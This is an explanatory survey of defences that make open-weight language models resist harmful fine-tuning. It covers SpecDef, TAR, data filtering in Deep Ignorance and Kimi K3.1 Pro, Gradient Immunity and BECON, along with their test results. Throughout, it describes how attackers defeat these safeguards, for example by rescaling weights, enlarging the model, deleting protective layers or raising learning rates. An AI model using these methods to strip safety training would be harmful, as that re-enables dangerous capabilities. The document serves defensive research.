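High curvature alone would only delay an attacker, who could use a tiny learning rate and train for longer. SpecDef aims to stop training altogether by exploiting the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of digits, so a very small update disappears in rounding. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models stop learning when the learning rate falls below about 0.000001. If α is large enough, training diverges at every learning rate high enough to change the weights.

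The dependence on precision creates a problem that the usefulness tests don't measure. The team tried quantising the protected model as a possible attack, which immediately destroyed its numerical stability. The attack therefore fails, but a SpecDef model would probably also not work for people who run 4-bit versions at home.

### Collapse instead of relearning

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the attacker tried to restore biosecurity knowledge that the unlearning method ELM had suppressed. In the other, the attacker fine-tuned an ordinary copy on harmful answers from BeaverTails. A run ended when the model reached 60% on the relevant score or when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. Rosati and colleagues call the second outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defence. Each cell gives the number of steps before the run ended and the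 score at that point, both averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Biosecurity, no SpecDef | Biosecurity, α = 10,000 | Harmful answers, no SpecDef | Harmful answers, α = 10,000 | Harmful answers, α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 steps, 61.6% | 13 steps, 20.4% | 293 steps, 61.9% | 13 steps, 61.7% | 10 steps, 4.3% |
| 0.000005 | 33 steps, 64.4% | 10 steps, 22.4% | 96 steps, 68.9% | 10 steps, 28.4% | 10 steps, 2.3% |
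| 0.000008 | 26 steps, 63.7% | 10 steps, 21.6% | 76 steps, 70.1% | 10 steps, 27.8% | 10 steps, 3.7% |
| 0.00001 | 26 steps, 65.8% | 10 steps, 21.7% | 63 steps, 65.1% | 10 steps, 26.8% | 10 steps, 2.9% |
| 0.00003 | 33 steps, 65.1% | 10 steps, 19.0% | 40 steps, 74.7% | 10 steps, 15.9% | 10 steps, 2.8% |

With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore the biosecurity knowledge diverged almost at once, and accuracy stayed below the 25% expected from guessing. No defence in the team's comparison of recovery times had a similar effect. Protecting refusals required a much higher multiplier, because training on harmful answers diverged in every run at every learning rate only when α reached one million.

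Too small a multiplier can be worse than none. At the lowest learning rate, with α at 10,000, at least one of the three runs reached 60% harmfulness without diverging in no more than about 20 steps, whereas the unprotected model needed 293. Inflated weights produce larger gradients, so each step changes the model's behaviour more, as long as the step size is small enough to keep training stable. Rosati and colleagues expected this and say that small multipliers are not meant to protect a model. But a developer has to choose α before release, without knowing what the attacker will try, and the two tests called for very different values.

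Sharp curvature around safe behaviour may also make that behaviour fragile. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studies how a small language model, Pythia-70M, loses fine-tuned behaviour when training on pre-training data resumes. It splits the damage from each training step into parts due to the slope and the curvature of the loss. The curvature part was more important when the fine-tuning data had been less diluted with pre-training text. Narrow safety training may therefore already leave refusals in a sharp region, where further training easily disturbs them.

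GPT-OSS-20B showed the same two-stage pattern under LoRA. Without SpecDef, the attack took 580 steps at the lowest of three learning rates and 193 at the highest. With α at 1,000, harmfulness reached 67% at the lowest rate in an average of 16 steps, although at least one run diverged. With α at 10,000, every run diverged within ten steps, and harmfulness was 26% at the lowest rate and zero at the other two.

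The lowest rate in the GPT-OSS-20B test was 0.0001, and an attacker could easily go lower. The team's experiments with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, suggest that this would help the attacker. In these experiments, the attacker used LoRA to reteach the model Van Gogh's style, which an earlier method had erased. With α at 10,000, SpecDef blocked this at learning rates down to 0.00001, but at 0.000001 the style came back about as well as it did in the unprotected model. Raising α to 100,000 extended the protection to 0.000001, and raising it to a million extended it to 0.0000001. The theory predicts this, since a tenfold increase in the weights requires a tenfold reduction in the step. A test at a few ordinary learning rates therefore can't establish that α is high enough.

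Some optimisers try to correct for curvature. In the two-direction example, an optimiser that measured the curvature and gave each direction its own step size would again need only seven steps. Rosati and colleagues tried three of these optimisers (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon), and Muon was the most effective. With α at 1,000, Muon at its best learning rate reached the attacker's target in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 for the unprotected model. With α at 100,000, it diverged in every run. These optimisers only estimate the curvature, and in a real network the sharp directions don't line up neatly with individual weights.

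Doubled perplexity is a fairly low threshold for collapse. A model that reaches it predicts text noticeably worse but isn't necessarily useless, and because each run ended there, the experiments don't show what further training would have done. Still, scores of 2% to 4% on harmful answers are hard to explain unless the model had largely stopped producing coherent ones.

SpecDef hinders honest users as well as attackers, because it raises the curvature of every loss, whatever data it comes from. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the method prevents all training. A SpecDef model therefore remains useful until someone fine-tunes it. That might suit a developer who wants people to run a model and not adapt it, but for everyone else it removes one of the main reasons to download open weights.

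### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues' theorem is about malicious attackers who study the defence and adapt to it. An attacker who knows that the weights have inflated singular values can rewrite the model as a larger one with the same outputs but far gentler curvature, then fine-tune the larger model.

The attacker needs only a modestly larger model. If M is the largest singular value in the network, making the model about k times as large can reduce that value to the k-th root of M. Suppose the attacker can train normally once the value is down to 1,000. The model must then be about twice as large if M is one million, and three times as large if M is one billion. The required model size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

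The proof has two parts, and its assumptions matter mostly for the first. The proof treats the network as a chain of weight matrices with fixed non-linear functions between them. The inputs must have a limited size, and the non-linear functions must not amplify signals much or bend too sharply. The weight matrices are then the only part of the curvature formula without an upper limit, so a defender has to use them to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. The second part shows that the attacker can always shrink the inflated values with the stated increase in model size. The result extends to modern language models if their attention and normalisation layers meet similar conditions. It assumes that the attacker understands the defence and has the resources for the larger model.

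The theorem covers only the size of the singular values, and the finding that training becomes fast again comes from experiments. The team applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. The extra layers increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To restore the attack, the team had to enlarge the protected model about four times when α was 100,000 and six times when α was a million. For 10 million they report a tenfold increase, although their parameter and memory figures correspond to about 5.7 times. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

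The extra time is trivial for an attack that needs so few steps. Memory is a more serious obstacle on large models. If the same ratios held for a model with 8 billion parameters, full protection would roughly double its size, and the attacker might have to train a model with more than 60 billion. That is beyond most home computers, but a company or a well-funded group could easily rent the hardware. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the extra time and memory deter only attackers with little skill or money. They also say that the version of SpecDef they tested is easier to undo than the theorem requires, because they did not try to disguise it.

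### Do meta-learned defences fall under the theorem?

Rosati and colleagues claim that this result applies to any method that protects open weights by maximising the time it takes to train on unsafe objectives. Taken literally, that includes TAR.

The proof covers only defences that leave the model's outputs unchanged and raise its curvature without limit. TAR changes the outputs a great deal, as its low maths and programming scores show, and it tries to slow the attacker by a useful amount, which can be finite. To extend the theorem to all defences that slow training, the team relies on its argument that moving the weights further away and trapping the attacker don't work. That argument is based on past failures and general results about deep networks. It is reasonable, but nobody has proved that a network can't be slow to learn harmful material for some other reason.

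TAR's behaviour under attack is a better guide to whether it belongs in this class, but the evidence is mixed. Sharp curvature would produce the unstable start to fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues observed. However, it should also disrupt training most at high learning rates, and TAR gives way fastest there. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's model on harmful answers at a learning rate of 0.000001, it had not quite reached 60% harmfulness after 2,597 steps, while ordinary Llama passed that mark in 293. At the four higher rates, TAR lasted 46 to 103 steps and ordinary Llama 40 to 96. Larger steps removed nearly all of the delay, which suggests that after the unstable start TAR slows the attacker mainly through a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat and each step achieves little.

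Other defences explicitly aim for flatness. Booster penalises steep harmful gradients, and the error bound behind PATCHER shrinks as curvature falls. *Antibody* (2026) trains the model into a flat region of the harmful loss, so that harmful examples produce very small gradients when fine-tuning begins.

In the two-direction example, flatness slows the harmful task without slowing the benign one. If the benign task needs a direction with curvature 1 and the harmful task needs one with curvature 0.01, then with a step size of 0.5 the benign task takes 7 steps and the harmful one 919. But an attacker who trains only on harmful data can raise the step size to 50 and also finish in 7 steps. In a real network, such a large step would disturb other abilities, which limits how far the attacker can raise it. Still, a fivefold increase in learning rate defeated PATCHER in most cases, which shows that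 an attacker can often use a larger step. Rosati and colleagues also object that flatter losses allow larger stable steps.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can close this gap by fixing the learning rate itself, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. *Antibody* is designed for such companies. During the customer's fine-tuning, it also weights each example in the loss so that harmful ones count for less.

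So the theorem does not show that meta-learned defences must fail. Those that flatten the harmful loss have a simpler weakness, which an attacker may be able to exploit without a larger model. Rosati and colleagues report that defences flattening the curvature are easier to undo than SpecDef, and that an attack based on their own framework defeats earlier defences.

### Slowing only the harmful task

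SpecDef's main fault for honest users is that it raises curvature for everybody. In principle, a defender could raise it only for the harmful task. Suppose a model has three directions, all with curvature 1, and the harmful task depends on the first and second while the benign task depends on the first and third. If the defender raises the curvature in the second direction to 100, the attacker has to cut the step size to 0.005, and learning along the first direction takes 919 steps. The benign loss doesn't depend on the second direction, so the honest user can keep a step size of 0.5 and needs 7 steps.

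This works only to the extent that the two tasks depend on different directions. Suppose the benign data also depend on the second direction, with a tenth of the harmful data's curvature. The largest curvature the honest user faces is then 10, and the same learning takes 90 steps. Someone fine-tuning a model with a biosecurity safeguard for vaccine research might face this slowdown.

Rosati and colleagues suggested doing this in a large network by matching particular singular values to the data whose learning the defender wants to block. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up the problem in a July 2026 paper, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. A distribution here means a source of data, such as harmful biology questions, from which both the defender and the attacker draw examples. A finite-sample guarantee holds when the defender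 has only a limited number of those examples, usually with a stated probability of being wrong. This matters for open weights because the defender never sees the attacker's dataset and has to estimate from other examples which directions harmful training will use.

The guarantee depends on what the attacker does. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), later work from the same group, describes both the paper discussed here and the SpecDef paper as studies of interventions that preserve a model's outputs, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". It also states that such assumptions have to specify which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the rule for choosing step sizes, and how the attacker samples the data. A guarantee for one such combination can be correct and still be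 of little use against an attacker who picks another. A robust guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack in a whole family.

If that family includes attackers who can rewrite the weights without changing the outputs, there is a ceiling on any guarantee:

guaranteed steps ≤ steps needed from the fastest version the attacker can reach

In one experiment in their October study, Rosati and colleagues removed an ability from a very small language model. Recovering the ability took 280 training steps. After they rescaled some of the weights without changing any of the model's outputs, recovery took 25. This was a single pair of runs, but since the two versions behave identically, the difference must come from how they respond to training.

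The limit applies to selective control as much as to SpecDef. If a defence leaves the model's outputs unchanged, the undefended model is a set of weights that produces the same outputs but learns quickly. The defence can hold only while the attacker doesn't know how to recover a fast-learning version or lacks the resources to do so. Selective control could therefore solve the honest user's problem without stopping an informed attacker. Its protection may also be limited to the chosen distribution, as PATCHER's largely was.

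*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), from researchers at Monash University, tries to improve on curvature by combining it with flatness. Earlier work on this kind of defence, which the paper calls model immunisation, tried to give harmful tasks a high condition number, but estimating the curvature of a large network took too much computation. The new method uses an estimate that needs less computation, and also steers the model towards plateaus, or flat regions, in the harmful loss. The paper tests it on company-run fine-tuning with some harmful data mixed in, on open-weight attacks that use only harmful data with varied training settings, and on attempts to restore unlearned knowledge. It reports that the model strongly resisted all three and kept most of its ability to learn benign tasks.

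The two-direction example suggests why the combination might do better than either part alone. A plateau slows the attacker only at ordinary step sizes, and a sharp direction elsewhere in the harmful loss would prevent larger steps. Sharp curvature does not slow a task that depends only on the sharp direction, but a plateau would. An attacker who first removed the sharp curvature, with the linear overhead given in the limit theorem, would still face the plateau but could cross it in larger steps.

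## Leaving hazardous material out of training

Meta-learned and curvature-based defences try to stop a model from regaining knowledge or behaviour it once had. A developer can instead remove the hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on larger models than other open studies of the time, which had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

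### A keyword list and a classifier

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a filter to keep out the hazardous biology that WMDP tests, and varied which documents it removed. When training on filtered data, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

The filter's first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which another language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents pass this text search, which takes little compute. In an optional second stage, a small classifier reads each flagged document and lets it through if it looks harmless.

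The stricter of the two main versions removes every document that the keyword list flags, about 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in the final part, when developers use more specialised text. The milder version adds the classifier in the final part only, where it removes about 5% of documents.

The keyword list removes a lot of ordinary science because its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On a test set that included web pages, it found 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the team used the classifier throughout training with a more lenient threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main part. By that standard, nearly nine in ten of the documents the keyword list removed there were harmless.

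| Test | No filter | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This matters because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test. For the second row, they measured the probability each model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives, and both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. But on multiple choice, the filters removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at taking such tests rather than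 knowledge of biology.

General ability hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes a model better.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 hazardous-biology papers. Each attack made two passes through the collection, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks trained all the weights, and the other two used LoRA.

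The filtered models learned some of the material, but O'Brien (2026), who co-led the project, says in a forum summary that their scores were still well below the unfiltered model's. By the paper's estimate, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defences that developers apply after training. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking only suppresses the knowledge that filtering keeps a model from learning.

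O'Brien and colleagues made no direct comparison with TAR because it took a lot of compute, was delicate to run, and had done badly in other teams' tests. They did test circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which they consider similar to TAR except that the simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

The experiment was also fairly favourable to filtering. The filter was well matched to the test because its keyword list came from the same collection of papers that the attackers used and that WMDP's questions draw on. A hazard that no benchmark describes would be harder to filter. The unfiltered model also lacked expert knowledge, so the filter had less to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

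Ten thousand steps took 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, and the attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be getting good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material might be harder to obtain. The experiment doesn't measure that difficulty, because its attackers already had the papers.

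O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that this would make them even harder to correct than leaving the subject out. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these versions into the final part of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

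### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of hazardous-biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using it, and combining the two methods gave the broadest protection. But when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary, every defence failed.

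In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness might matter little, since a person who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he no longer finds this argument convincing because it relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He said that AI agents now help him a great deal even with programming, which he already knows how to do. A capable agent can search for documents, combine them and act on the result. As models improve, missing knowledge may therefore become a smaller obstacle, even if filters work as well as before.

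### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Moonshot's most capable open-weight model, with about 3 trillion parameters and major advances in coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills.

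On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores of 33.3% for its previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Whether that is a good result depends on the aim. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, and the released model does not beat DeepSeek's on this test, as the unfiltered version would have. But 81% is a poor result for anyone who hoped filtering would produce a model that can't hack, and O'Brien also calls the results weak.

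Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug to fix it already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for filtering. Timing may also have mattered, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, as Constantin reports. If Moonshot filtered only the new data, whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights.

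The two scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

### Why missing knowledge does not guarantee slow learning

Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, said in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Rosati and colleagues challenged this claim in their October 2026 study of information removal, using the unfiltered and strictly filtered models that Casper's team had released.

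They first changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its outputs identical. Then they trained each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps of gradient descent. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

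The change completely removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions used in training. Rosati and colleagues also slowed the unfiltered model's learning by making the opposite kind of change to it. It then needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% on the training questions, and finished at 42.7% on new ones, below the filtered model. An unfiltered model can therefore look as tamper-resistant as a filtered one, even though it has learned from all the hazardous text.

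Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can make such changes. The results on new questions support a somewhat weaker conclusion. On those questions, the change closed about three fifths of the gap and left the filtered model six points behind, though that difference is uncertain because there were only three runs. New questions are the better test of whether a model has learned the subject, because it can memorise the answers to its training questions. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used test questions instead of scientific papers, so the change might not help as much in a long attack.

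The theoretical part of the challenge is more secure. Rosati and colleagues give a small example in which the absence of information in a model does not guarantee slow relearning. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the harmful task be to predict a label Y that always equals X. The model predicts aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is zero for every input, so it contains no information about Y.

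The attacker trains the model to reduce the squared error. Because Y = X and X² = 1, the loss is

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at release. One step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model now predicts every label correctly.

This could also be a perfectly filtered model, whose weight a stayed at zero because training included no examples of the harmful task. It learns the task instantly because its input already contains everything the task requires, and only the connection to the output is missing. A filtered language model is partly similar. Its training left out the hazardous papers but included general science and gave it the ability to process technical text, both of which should help it learn from those papers later.

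A slightly larger example shows that the delay can also be endless. Suppose the model predicts abX, where a and b are its two weights. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero, and one step again solves the task. If both weights are zero, the output is also always zero, but so are both gradients, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights. The two versions relearn at such different speeds even though neither contains any information about the label.

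Information can also remain in a model without making relearning fast. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model on a target task at different points during longer training on other material. Relearning the task tended to take longer when it had come early in training, because later training had weakened its effect.

Leaving information out of training therefore can't by itself guarantee any delay beyond the first step. To guarantee a longer delay, a developer would also need to show something about how the model learns. Filtering is still useful, as Rosati and colleagues say. It can slow an attack by leaving the model further from the harmful behaviour or without features that the attack needs. Biology also involves many separate facts, whereas the model in the example has to learn only one number.

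In comments from autumn 2026, O'Brien also retreats from the earlier optimism, though he doesn't address this experiment. He worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning hazardous material or reasoning about it. Existing meta-learned defences are designed to prevent the learning.

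### Before pre-training or after it

Filtering adds little compute if a developer is about to train a model anyway. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive version added 0.83% to the training compute, mostly because it used a large language model to prepare the keyword list and the classifier's training data. But a developer who already has a finished model would have to pre-train a new one. TAR avoids this because it starts from an existing model, although its simulated attacks take a lot of compute by the standards of fine-tuning.

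The developer also has to choose what to filter before seeing what the model can do. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice a faulty filter until the end of a long training run. A meta-learned defence is easier to revise before release, as happened with TAR.

Unlike TAR, filtering removes knowledge without interfering with the learning process, so there is no obvious reason for it to slow honest users' training on unrelated tasks, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure this. But honest users who need the missing biology would have to teach it to the model, and anything that makes this easier for them also makes it easier for an attacker.

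Models that learn faster may also need stricter filters. Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so even a filter that catches 98% of hazardous text can miss a lot of it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, and models that learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. If they do, the filter will have to remove more harmless text too.

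Filtering training data is poorly suited to making models refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxic language, willingness to answer harmful requests or a narrow scientific topic. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models, even though both had received safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering gave no consistent advantage against harmful fine-tuning.

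They suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to refuse it, and that complying with harmful requests, unlike answering biology questions, requires no precise facts. For harms that require little specialised knowledge, such as harassment or simple fraud, an attacker therefore has almost nothing to reteach a model trained on filtered data. Meta-learning can at least target refusal directly, as TAR, Booster and PATCHER do.

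## The argument that easy teaching and lasting safety conflict

If honest users can easily teach a filtered model the biology it lacks, so can an attacker. A more general version of this argument holds that no open-weight model can be both easy to teach and hard to corrupt:

1. Harmful and benign tasks draw on the same abilities, such as following instructions, recalling facts and writing code.
2. How fast a model learns depends on properties of its weights, and these properties affect harmful and benign learning alike.
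3. So whatever slows harmful learning also slows benign learning, and whatever keeps a model easy to teach keeps it easy to corrupt.

The conclusion follows only if harmful and benign tasks overlap almost completely in what they require. If a harmful task needs something that benign tasks don't, a defender can try to obstruct only that. With partial overlap, the defence still makes fine-tuning harder for honest users, but to a lesser degree.

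The claim about shared abilities fits some subjects much better than others. It fits hacking well, since filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking skill. It fits poorly with Henderson and colleagues' small network, which still recognised professions after they blocked it from learning gender. Hazardous biology is in between, because O'Brien and colleagues' filters barely affected general knowledge, but the stricter one removed a lot of ordinary science.

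SpecDef clearly illustrates the claim about learning speed, because it sharpens the curvature for all data and so prevents all training. Distribution-specific curvature control is meant to avoid this by sharpening only the directions that harmful data use. The PATCHER tests give mixed evidence. The models that learned the most maths lost the most safety at one learning rate, but not at a higher one.

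A simple ratio expresses the disagreement:

selectivity = slowdown of harmful learning / slowdown of benign learning

Each slowdown is the number of steps the protected model needs divided by the number an unprotected model needs. If a defence makes an attack take ten times as long and ordinary fine-tuning twice as long, its selectivity is 10/2 = 5. If the argument is right, every defence should have a selectivity close to 1. Most published tests measure performance on benign tasks after a fixed amount of training instead of counting steps, so they allow only a rough estimate.

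### The case for selective resistance

The opposing view is that a defender can find enough differences between harmful and benign learning to slow only the harmful kind. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and others, 2024) includes this aim in its four proposed conditions for a successful defence.

Resistance means that the model's harmfulness stays at or below a limit φ during harmful fine-tuning. The defender chooses the limit and the measure of harmfulness. Strong resistance holds however long the attacker trains, while weak resistance holds for more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Stability means that the protected model does harmless tasks about as well as the original. Generalisation means that the protection holds against harmful examples the defender did not have, whether from the same kind of harm or, more ambitiously, from a different kind.

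Trainability means that the protected model can learn a new harmless task about as well as the original, and about as fast:

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where t₁ is the number of steps the protected model takes, t₂ the number the original takes and ε a small tolerance. A defence that meets both this condition and the resistance condition must have high selectivity.

The paper calls trainability optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. It recommends trainability anyway, because without it honest users would press for ways to undo the defence, which attackers could then use.

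*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) also aims to make a model hard to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on other tasks. Its analysis covers only linear models, where the attacker trains a single layer on top of fixed features.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to make the selection inside a language model. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last Transformer layer. It turns a hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, into

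(hWhᵀ)h

The team chooses a symmetric matrix W for which hW is zero whenever h is the hidden state of one of the defender's harmful examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW, so the gradient is zero for these examples, and training on them leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. Harmless examples mostly have different hidden states, so the model can still learn from them. A second fixed layer reverses the distortion to restore the model's normal outputs.

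Huang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset and found that the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. On the easier datasets, the layer let most safe examples through, but the trade-off between safety and usefulness was clearer with unsafe examples from BeaverTails.

The design works only if the attacker leaves the two layers in place. Together they return almost exactly the hidden state they receive, so they would normally pass gradients through almost unchanged. They block gradients only because they apply a separate rule when the program computes them. An attacker who deletes both layers gets nearly the same model without that rule. Huang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the publisher protects a small part of the model, for example through encryption, but an ordinary open-weight release has no such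 protection.

### Direct measurements of trainability

RepNoise, the defence that pushes internal representations of harmful text towards noise, has some of the best published results on trainability. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with and without the defence on five text-generation tasks. They chose tasks that the model did badly on before training, so that any learning would be clear. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports a similar test of its method, BECON, which combines sharp curvature with plateaus in the harmful loss. In the table, the RepNoise scores measure word overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 1, and the BECON scores are accuracies.

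| Defence | Benign task | Undefended model after training | Protected model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Five text-generation tasks | 0.83, 0.74, 0.53, 0.66, 0.25 | 0.83, 0.74, 0.53, 0.67, 0.25 |
| BECON | Film reviews (SST2) | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| BECON | Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| BECON | School maths (GSM8K) | 18.2% | 16.0% |

RepNoise made no visible difference to benign learning. In the same study, an attack with 1,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.47 and the RepNoise model's to only 0.08. These results suggest that RepNoise hinders harmful learning much more than benign learning.

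These results have two weaknesses as evidence, however. First, each benign test compared scores after one full pass through the data, and a slower learner could have caught up by then. Second, the protection was fragile. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data or a different set of harmful questions can defeat it, and it also failed in Qi and colleagues' independent tests. Training on one of the five harmless tasks weakened it too, and the attack with 1,000 examples then raised harmfulness to 0.27.

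BECON's results are more mixed. The protected model lost about an eighth of its maths score but learned to sort news better than the original did. Before any further training, it had also lost 4.6 and 3.7 points on two of four tests of general ability.

The maths result depends on which model BECON is compared with. In another experiment in the same paper, a model with plain safety training reached only 12.2% on maths after fine-tuning on clean data, while the BECON model again scored 16.0%. Both experiments probably used the same settings, since BECON's score was identical. If so, plain safety training reduced trainability more than BECON did.

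The paper also tested BECON's two components separately, on maths data that contained 20% harmful examples. Adding the curvature component to plain safety training cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%, and adding the plateau component instead cut them to 10.4%. Each component also raised the maths score, from 10.9% to about 15%. The improvement on both measures in this test is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the argument.

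Stronger attacks largely remove the advantage. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers that BECON's developers measured after LoRA training on harmful data alone.

| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

Multiplying the learning rate by five had a similar effect, raising BECON's figure after five passes from 1.0% to 34.3%. The developers conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The best evidence for selective resistance therefore comes from tests in which attackers train briefly and at a low learning rate.

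Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They require that a protected model still adapt to benign tasks, ideally as well as the original. They tested four defences, mainly on image models, by changing the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights one at a time. In many cases, the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

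One of these changes, which bears on the claim about learning speed, rescales the weights in each attention layer, the part of a model that relates different parts of its input. The attacker multiplies two weight matrices by a number c and divides two others by c, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. A LoRA update of a given size then has c times more effect when applied to the shrunken matrices and c times less when applied to the enlarged ones. This rescaling could help an honest user who finds a protected model slow to learn, but it helps an attacker just as much.

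### What the 2025 trade-off theory proves

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of what happens when a user who wants to keep a model safe teaches it a new task. This is narrower than a proof that easy teaching and lasting safety must conflict, which the title seems to suggest.

One option is to mix safety examples into the training data, which means minimising

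task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets how much safety counts. Chen and colleagues define the capability gap as the amount by which the final task loss exceeds the lowest possible one. They prove that

capability gap ≤ λ Σ D(x) · KL(x)

The sum runs over the prompts x that appear in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two datasets' answers to x differ.

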